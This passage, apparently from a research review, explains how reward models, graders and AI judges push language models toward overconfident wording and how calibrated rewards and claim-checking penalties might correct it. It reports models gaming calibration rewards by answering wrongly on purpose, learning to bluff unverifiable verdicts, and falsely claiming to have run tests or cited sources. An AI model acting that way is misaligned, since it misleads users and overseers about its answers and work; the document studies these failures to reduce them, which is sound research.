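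Pretraining also produces false statements that such phrases can be attached to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much the model has missed. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model (one with no training after pretraining) should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The titles of obscure works are almost as arbitrary, which may help explain invented citations. Three chatbots each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

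Base models can be well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the base version of GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched its accuracy. The match worsened after reinforcement learning, so later training may account for much of the overconfidence.

### Before and after human feedback

Zhou and colleagues gave their prompts to several versions of the same models. OpenAI's GPT-3 family included a base model, a model trained further on human instructions, and one trained with human feedback. The first two used more hedges than certainty phrases, and the third did the reverse. The LLaMA-2 family showed a similar shift, though its smallest chat model still used more hedges. These were finished products that may have differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that human feedback caused the change.

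To look for a cause, the researchers tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with certainty phrases 0.82, and openings with hedges −1.86.

Certainty phrases therefore scored well below plain statements, but they can still overtake hedges during training. RLHF usually rewards high scores while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result of that trade-off is:

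New share of answers ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 4 and the model starts with the shares below.

| Kind of answer | Old share | Score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 50% | 4.03 | 76% |
| Certainty phrase | 20% | 0.82 | 14% |
| Hedge | 30% | −1.86 | 10% |

Certainty phrases become rarer, but hedges decline even more, so certainty phrases now outnumber them. When a prompt requires an epistemic marker, certainty phrases rise from 40% to 57% of answers. Zhou and colleagues' audit of nine models, described earlier, found much the same pattern.

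The researchers also examined four preference datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model.

| | Texts that raters chose | Texts that raters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a certainty phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contained a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

In direct comparisons with texts containing certainty phrases such as "I'm certain", raters chose plain texts 9% more often and texts with hedges such as "I'm not sure" 8% less often. The raters therefore disliked hedges, and favoured certainty phrases only when the alternative was a hedged text.

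These differences are small, and hedged texts may have lost for other reasons, such as being less complete. The reward model's differences are much larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its gap of 5.89 points would give a plain statement a 99.7% chance of being preferred to a hedged one. Part of this gap probably comes from the test, which gave the reward model only a few words to score, while raters usually read whole answers.

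### Five newer tests of the same bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, on four sets of questions. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." If a reward model is capable of judging the answers, they argue, its scores r should follow this order:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

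A hedge may lower a right answer's score and raise a wrong answer's, but it should never put a right answer below a wrong one. An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first two columns below, which cover MMLU, and show no loss in the third, which averages all four sets.

| Reward model | Wrong answer scores higher with a hedge | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge |
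|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |

In nearly all the results, reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged right ones, and the average loss of accuracy was 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models, did this more than half the time on MMLU. The exception was AllenAI's model on a set with especially plausible wrong answers, where the hedged answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

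DeBERTa is the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues tested earlier. Its small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it judges hedges better, because its accuracy was already low. On a separate set of mathematics problems, it picked the right answer only 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

The bias also barely depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

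### Removing one direction

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each answer's activations h:

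h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α is the strength of the correction, normally 1. If a hedge adds 2 to p · h and the reward model subtracts 3 points for each unit, the hedge lowers the score by 6 points. The correction sets p · h to zero for every answer, so the hedge no longer lowers the score through this direction. Activations at right angles to this direction stay the same.

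After the correction, hedging reduced accuracy by close to zero on average. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The correction also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't.

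The method was less reliable for explicit confidence labels. In a test adapted from Leng and colleagues, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers. They then measured the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. Full-strength correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The directions that represented confidence labels in Skywork-Llama-8B evidently also contained useful information. Half-strength correction left its correlation at 0.35, so developers would need to tune the strength for each reward model.

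The method also failed to fix excessive agreement with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. All these tests used questions with known answers, and the main test of hedges used a single wording.

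### Right-or-wrong grading

Models can also learn to avoid expressing doubt when tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is therefore always the better strategy under this grading. On 100 questions where its guesses have a 10% chance of being right, a model that guesses scores about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements, while a model that says it doesn't know scores zero and makes no false statements.

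Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains invented facts.

This argument explains why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they say "I'm certain". A grader that scores only the chosen option gives the same point to "B", "I'm certain it's B" and "it might be B", so a model is penalised for declining to answer but not for hedging. This probably leads to more wrong guesses phrased as plain statements, which players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game trusted almost as much as answers with certainty phrases.

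Kalai and colleagues proved the claim about scores mathematically, but they did not train models under different grading rules. Whether grading has this effect in practice depends on how much developers train models on such scores or use them to choose between versions. The change in GPT-4's calibration fits the argument, but it doesn't show that grading caused the change.

### AI judges and hedged answers

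Some graders do respond to hedges, because they are language models. Developers use these AI judges to run benchmarks and to supply rewards during training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of these judges.

The researchers gave each judge a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark, to which they had added certainty phrases or hedges without changing the content. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

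| Judge | Plain statement | Certainty phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Four of the five judges ranked the wording in the same order as OpenAssistant's reward model, even though they had the reference answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model would lose the point on about one in five right answers by adding a hedge. Human judges with the same reference answers were almost unaffected, marking 87.3% of plain answers correctly and 87.0% of hedged ones. That comparison used only 100 answers, but it suggests people may penalise hedges less when they can check the answer.

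Hedges can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither used markers, but only 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to its answers. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to markers, so the newest judges may be less affected than these 2024 models.

### Judges and readers that defer to authority

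Sourcing phrases can sway AI judges too. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Guiming Chen and colleagues with showing earlier that year that fabricated citations could make AI judges less accurate. In their own test, Ye and colleagues had a model add an invented book reference to one of two answers and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher test, adding fake studies to wrong answers and making right answers casual or hedged. Because both answers change, a different verdict can't be attributed to the fake studies alone. Human preferences may also encourage these phrases, since Search Arena's users favoured answers with more sources and Hou and colleagues' researchers favoured more diverse ones.

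More recent experiments tested models as readers instead of judges. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, where X was a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Every version of the note named the same wrong answer, but in the five open models a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified source" wording had the most.

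In most of the models, the source note had more effect than a user's claim to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra also found separate directions for these two effects in the models' activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Training a model not to defer to its users may therefore leave it vulnerable to phrases about sources.

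*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) varied the wording in more detail, using the same model and questions it reliably answered correctly. A note that said "The answer is B" caused 16 points more error than "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." The difference was 27 points when the note included a persuasive false argument. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant added about 10 points without the argument and 25 with it. The two authorities had almost the same effect.

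In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise, and found that the endorser's level of expertise mattered. On medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician endorsed a wrong one. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points, so deference is useful if the authority is reliable. An AI judge that deferred in this way would reward an authoritative phrase whether or not the answer was right.

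### Where deference comes from

This deference may originate in pretraining rather than in human raters' preference for agreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines multiple-choice prompts with misleading cues, such as "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting just eight attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors. Replacing some of the key weights in such heads with those from the base model barely changed how often the trained model followed cues, which suggests that the mechanism already existed after pretraining.

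Ordinary training then activated the tendency to follow misleading cues. After training on about 200 general examples of an assistant's answers, none containing a misleading cue, a base model followed such cues in chat as often as a fully instruction-tuned model did. The final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests. That stage rewarded answers that software could verify, so the increase didn't require human raters at that point. The cues did not include "verified source" notes, which may depend on other parts of the model.

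Gupta and colleagues also found that comparing base and trained models in chat format exaggerated the effect of training, because most base models answered few questions correctly in that format. When both received plain text, training reduced cue-following in four of six models. A similar problem could affect Zhou and colleagues' comparison, since base models may not understand an instruction to state their certainty.

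### From scores to habits

The weakest evidence in this account is for the claim that biased scores shape a model's habits. Experiments show directly that reward models and AI judges penalise hedges, and that authoritative wording changes models' answers. None of these studies compared the wording of a language model trained on biased scores with that of a copy trained on corrected scores. Fein and colleagues note that they did not examine how far the biases pass into trained models. The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models before and after human feedback, but it covers only certainty phrases and hedges.

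The evidence that training produces sourcing phrases is weaker, since a judge's response to fake citations doesn't show that training on its verdicts would produce more of them. For claims of checking or expertise, the case is mostly inference, because these studies didn't measure how reward models score "I tested this" or "as a doctor" in an assistant's own answer.

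## How training can penalise unearned claims

Fein and colleagues' correction stops a reward model from marking answers down for hedging, but it doesn't penalise an unearned "I'm certain". A penalty has to depend on something other than the wording. For a certainty phrase, it depends on whether the answer was right, and for a sourcing phrase or a checking claim, on the source itself or the log of tool calls.

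### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is a proper scoring rule that works as a penalty:

Penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, and readers take its wording to mean either 95% or 60% confidence.

| Wording read as | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
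|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% sure | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For stated confidence q and a true chance p of being right, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first part depends only on how hard the question is for the model, and is 0.24 when p is 0.6. The second part penalises misstated confidence, and is 0.35², or 0.1225, for the model that states 95% confidence. Understating confidence by 35 points adds the same penalty.

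The Brier score alone is a bad training reward because a model can answer "Paris" to every question about African capitals, say it is 0% sure, and receive no penalty.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

Reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

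The average reward is then p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right, and it earns the most overall by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the example above, the model earns 0.36 on average if it sounds 60% sure and 0.2375 if it sounds 95% sure. If the reward were correctness alone, it would average 0.6 either way.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that high confidence would sometimes be unwarranted. After reasoning, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

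| Reward used in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also helped on the other datasets, where training on correctness alone had made calibration worse than in the base model. The error there was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

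Part of the improvement could have come from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, but its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the penalty, its error rose to just 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

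### Comparing the formulas

The size of the penalty matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares reward formulas by training small models with each one and checking for "confidence reward hacking", in which a model learns to answer wrongly so that its low confidence will be accurate.

Doubling the Brier penalty can reward a model for giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An honest, well-calibrated answer with probability p of being right then scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, an honest answer scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence scores 0. Under the ordinary penalty, the honest answer would score 0.16 on average.

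The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it has no lower limit.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
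| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy under the doubled penalty fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Some models just wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty. It barely changed on the easier BigMath set, so a developer who tested the formula only on BigMath would have missed the problem.

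Developers may want to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, since a confident error can do more harm than an unnecessary hedge. One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues tested does this by giving a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time, claiming 95% confidence instead of 60% lowers its average reward by 0.48, while claiming 25% lowers it by only 0.10. Good incentives don't guarantee that training will go well, however. The formula gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but Qwen2.5-3B answered only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems correctly when trained with it, compared with 53.1% when rewarded for correctness alone.

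The best-supported reward is correctness minus the ordinary Brier penalty. It kept Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy within about two points of correctness-only training at every difficulty level on all four datasets, and it produced well-calibrated confidence on BigMath. No reward formula gave the highest accuracy everywhere. The models tested had at most about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones could respond differently.

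### Rewards without an answer key

All these formulas depend on whether an answer is right. Much of what chatbots do, such as giving advice or drafting a letter, has no answer key, so developers rely on reward models instead. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores from 0 to 10 to identical answers and found that reward models consistently gave better ratings to the versions with higher confidence scores, whether the answer was good or bad. They tried two corrections.

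The first method retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of answers in which one was clearly better and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the better answer over its low-confidence copy, and to do the reverse for the worse answer.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. Software removes the confidence score from the answer, and the reward model scores the remaining text. If that score is R, the running average of recent scores is A, and the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is s, the new reward is:

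Reward = R + 2 × (R − A) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.

| Reward model's score for the answer | Reward if 90% confident | Reward if 10% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (better than average) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 (worse than average) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Confidence now raises the reward only on answers that score above the average. Unlike the Brier score, this formula doesn't maximise the expected reward when the model states its true confidence. The reward is linear in s, so the best choice is full confidence for any answer expected to score even slightly above average and none for the rest. The formula also uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, and a persuasive falsehood can score highly.

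Both corrections improved calibration on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without a general loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard training. Leng and colleagues tested the models on questions with known answers, so the benefit for open-ended advice is harder to judge.

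### Giving words a number

These methods train models to state their confidence as a number, but most chatbot answers express it in words. To penalise an unearned "I'm certain" with the Brier score, a trainer has to decide what probability the phrase stands for.

One way to measure how much confidence a phrase expresses is to use a list of phrases with numerical ratings. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored biographies written by a model. They gave Claude 2 a short list of phrases with the probabilities that people had assigned to them in an earlier study, and let it estimate values for other phrases. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a list from the judgments of AI models. One model inserted each hedge into a set of statements that nobody could verify, and three others rated how confident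 the results sounded. The researchers recorded the average and spread of the ratings for each hedge.

This mapping is the weak point of any such penalty, because training can only correct errors that can be detected using the list. If the list puts "likely" at 70%, a model that uses the word for answers that are right 70% of the time gets the best possible score for them. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 90% is still overconfident by 20 points, and further training won't help. A better list won't solve the problem either if another reader takes the word to mean 60%, because no single number fits both readers. People's readings of "possible" varied even more widely in the experiments mentioned earlier.

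Training can also change how users read a model's phrases. If a model learns to hedge more, users may take its remaining phrases as more certain than the list assumes, as players did with the hedging agent in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game.

Plain statements also need a number, probably a high one, since people treat them much like certainty phrases. If the list omits them, a model can avoid the penalty by deleting "I'm certain" without otherwise changing the answer.

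### Simulated listeners

A trainer can avoid a fixed list by having another model play the reader. In Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, the method works like this:

1. A model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, expressing its confidence in its own words.
2. Software removes the answer itself from each response, so that a second model, the listener, has to judge by the wording.
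3. The listener accepts or rejects each response.
4. The researchers rank the results. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects come joint first, then right answers that it rejects, and last of all wrong answers that it accepts.
5. The first model trains on pairs of responses to the same question, learning to favour the one that ranks higher.

The listener responds to tone and detail as well as to explicit phrases, so the method covers cues that a list of phrases would miss. Five people judged the answers Mistral 7B gave to trivia questions before and after the training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew.

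| | Before training (79 answers) | After training (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This is rare evidence that such training changes what people do, although it comes from only five judges and an old, small model. In a larger automatic test, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. Its tone could also become rude on easy questions. For example, it added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when asked for the month of the attack.

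The ranking in step 4 does not depend on whether factual claims in the supporting phrases are true. Before training, the model supported its Pearl Harbor answer with "I remember reading about the event in school", which is false of any language model. Because the answer was right, this response would rank joint first if the listener accepted it. A method that makes phrases more informative can therefore also reward unearned ones.

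Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages to write paragraphs with confidence statements. First, they had Llama write many paragraphs on the same topic, used another model to summarise them with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used a paragraph from Llama to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. Llama's reward was the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. If the reader gave that answer 80%, the reward was −0.22, and if it gave 20%, the reward was −1.61.

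Human readers who relied on the resulting paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than those who relied on paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. The paragraphs were harder to read, however. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, six of the seven sentences contain a statement of confidence or doubt.

### Metacognitive feedback

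*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) aims for faithful calibration. The model gives each sentence of its answer a confidence score. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence by repeated sampling, as Liu and Cohan did, and reward scores that match this estimate. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

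The new element is a second prediction. The model also estimates what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the researchers compare this estimate with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those the model assesses more accurately have more influence on what it learns. Training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model's estimate is more accurate. If half of the scores are faithful, an estimate of 90% gives a Z of 0.84 and a multiplier of 1.84, while an estimate of 50% gives a multiplier of 2.

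After training, another model rewrites the answer to replace each score with a suitable hedge. The table shows a refined version of cMFG, the faithfulness score described earlier, averaged over ten datasets.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Same rewards, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the multiplier, after rewriting in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

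The models trained on only 2,000 questions about films, books and people, but the gains extended to mathematics and science. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. For comparison, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 on that measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

The small loss in the last row suggests that rewriting can express a score in words without distorting it much. However, a faithful answer can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well internal confidence matched accuracy. For Llama, the Brier score was worse with the multiplier (0.26) than without it (0.20).

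### Rewriting the finished answer

Yeh and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and correct its wording afterwards. Their most effective version samples 20 answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats the size of the largest group as a measure of confidence. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then adjusts this measure:

Adjusted confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

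Here logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and w and b are fitted numbers. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, an original confidence of 90% becomes about 65%. The system finds the five hedges on its list closest to the adjusted confidence, and another model adds suitable ones to the answer.

Across five open models, this cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. When the researchers fitted the formula on one dataset and used it on another, the reduction ranged from 30% to 62%. Three AI models stood in for the readers, and people may read the new wording differently. Sampling 20 answers to every question takes a lot of compute.

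Rewriting can't make a wrong answer right, but it avoids any loss of ability from retraining. It also lets a developer revise the list of hedges for a new audience without retraining the model. For questions with known answers, it would be sensible to combine the two approaches by training the model's numerical confidence with correctness minus the Brier penalty, then converting the numbers into words. The studies of simulated listeners, metacognitive feedback and rewriting used different models and measures, so their results don't establish which works best.

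### Checking claims of fact

None of these rewards asks whether "According to Britannica" or "I ran the tests" is true. A model could invent a source for every right answer and lose nothing. To penalise such claims, a trainer has to check them separately from the answer. For a citation, software can do this in four steps:

1. Find each sentence that credits a claim to a source.
2. Open the source. If it doesn't exist, the citation fails.
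3. Have a model judge whether the text supports the sentence.
4. Add to the reward for each supported sentence and subtract for each citation that fails.

The trainer should also count phrases such as "studies show" as failed citations. Otherwise the model could earn more reward by naming fewer sources, as it could if the reward measured only citation precision.

For a claim that the model has checked something, the software compares the sentence with the log of tool calls, as in the audits of coding agents described earlier, and reduces the reward if the log doesn't support the claim.

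Expertise claims need no outside record, so the trainer's only difficulty is recognising role-play that the user has requested.

### The deterrence condition

Automatic checks will miss some false claims, so the penalty has to make up for the ones that escape. Suppose a false claim adds g to the reward, perhaps because it makes the answer look more thorough, and the check catches it with probability d. A caught claim loses a penalty P. On average, the claim earns g − dP, so it stops paying only when:

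P > g ÷ d

If g is 0.1 and d is 0.2, the penalty must be more than 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 is three times the gain, but the false claim would still earn 0.04 on average, so training would continue to reinforce it.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Penalty needed when the gain is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 87% | More than 0.115 |
| 20% | More than 0.5 |
| 1% | More than 10 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

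The first row uses the share of unfaithful claims that GPT-6 Astra found in Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents. The last row applies to a claim such as "I double-checked the total" when the model could have done the check without a tool call.

A very large penalty can deter true claims too, because checks wrongly flag some of them. If a true claim is flagged with probability e, its average reward is g − eP, which turns negative once the penalty P exceeds g ÷ e. With g at 0.1 and e at 5%, a penalty above 2 would teach the model not to report even the checks it had really made. The useful range in the 20% case is then from 0.5 to 2. If e is as high as d, there is no useful range, because any penalty that deters false claims also deters true ones.

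The chance of detection, d, also varies between claims. A model that loses reward for "I ran the tests" may shift to "I reviewed the code carefully", which is harder to check. A trainer would need to estimate d for each kind of claim and re-estimate it as training changes the wording.

### Trials with verdicts that cannot be checked

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested what happens when a false statement is rewarded and no check can catch it. In one task, a model read a short program and called it either correct or buggy. "Correct" always earned a reward b, even on a buggy program, because tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there is none. "Buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

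On a buggy program, a model can therefore bluff and be sure of a reward b, or try to find the bug and get a reward r only if it succeeds. If its attempts succeed with probability p, honesty earns a higher expected reward when p × r is greater than b. One model's attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. When a trainer can't detect bluffs, no penalty can meet the deterrence condition, but the trainer can still increase the reward for the honest alternative.

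The researchers tested this threshold in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict in 20% or fewer of the cases where bluffing was rewarded. Models that started well below the threshold generally learned to bluff. In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the right verdict from a collapsed model's activations using a simple method, so the model had kept the information that its answers misreported.

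Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. In four runs at 95% of the threshold, honesty fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model got better at supplying valid proof. In four comparison runs, the honest verdict received a random reward with the same initial average, and honesty collapsed in all four because improvement did not increase the reward.

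Rewarding honesty too much also did harm. When p × r was twice b, both code models recognised correct programs about as often as before. When it was three times b, they labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, and reported bugs in the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success with a temporary increase in the reward. They trained a model on a harder set of logic puzzles with a large reward for honesty, then cut the reward to 92% of the original threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest, compared with 4% to 15% for the same model trained at the lower reward from the start.

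These models gave verdicts in a fixed format, which is simpler than reporting on hours of work. The trial supports the general idea that a large enough penalty can deter unearned claims, but it didn't penalise models for reporting checks that a log could show they hadn't run.

The closest trial for sourcing phrases trained models on where to put citations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people choose which sentence in pairs from Wikipedia needed a citation more. People favoured medical statements most strongly. Some models chose sentences containing numbers up to 22.6% less often than people did, and sentences containing personal names up to 20.1% less often.

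Training on these choices raised agreement with people by 9% to 12% in three of five models and slightly lowered it in the other two. Better citation placement would help readers find a source where they most want one. But the trial did not test whether a source supported its sentence, so a model could get a perfect score for attaching an invented reference to a medical claim. The trial therefore provides no evidence on how well a penalty for false citations would work.

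### Blanket hedging, lost accuracy and dropped phrases

A model can reduce its calibration error by hedging everything equally, like the model in the earlier example that marked every answer "60% sure". The Brier score penalises such a model more than one that matches its confidence to its accuracy on different questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, or 60% overall. If it always says "60% sure", its average penalty is 0.24. If it says "90% sure" on the first half and "30% sure" on the second, the penalty falls to 0.15. Trainers who use the Brier score should therefore see less blanket hedging than those who reward low calibration error alone.

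Rewarding "I don't know" too highly can make a model decline questions it could answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that could solve about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, and gave it a fixed reward for declining. By their threshold, declining becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds 70% of the reward for a right answer. When the reward for declining was high enough, the model attempted 20% of the problems or fewer.

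Accuracy can also fall without any such incentive. Damani and colleagues gave one version of their model examples of written uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. It had the lowest calibration error of any version on unrelated datasets, at 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that the examples made it forget other skills. A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. Band and colleagues found that their models wrote more accurate biographies partly because they made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

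Penalising phrases such as "I'm certain" may also remove them without correcting the errors they accompany. Suppose a model writes "I'm certain" on 16 wrong answers, and training teaches it to give the same answers as plain statements. At the rates in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, users would have acted on about 14 of the 16 before the training (89%) and about 14 after it (86%). The count of unearned certainty phrases would nevertheless fall from 16 to zero. To detect this, a developer would have to count every wrong answer without a hedge, whether or not it contains a certainty phrase.

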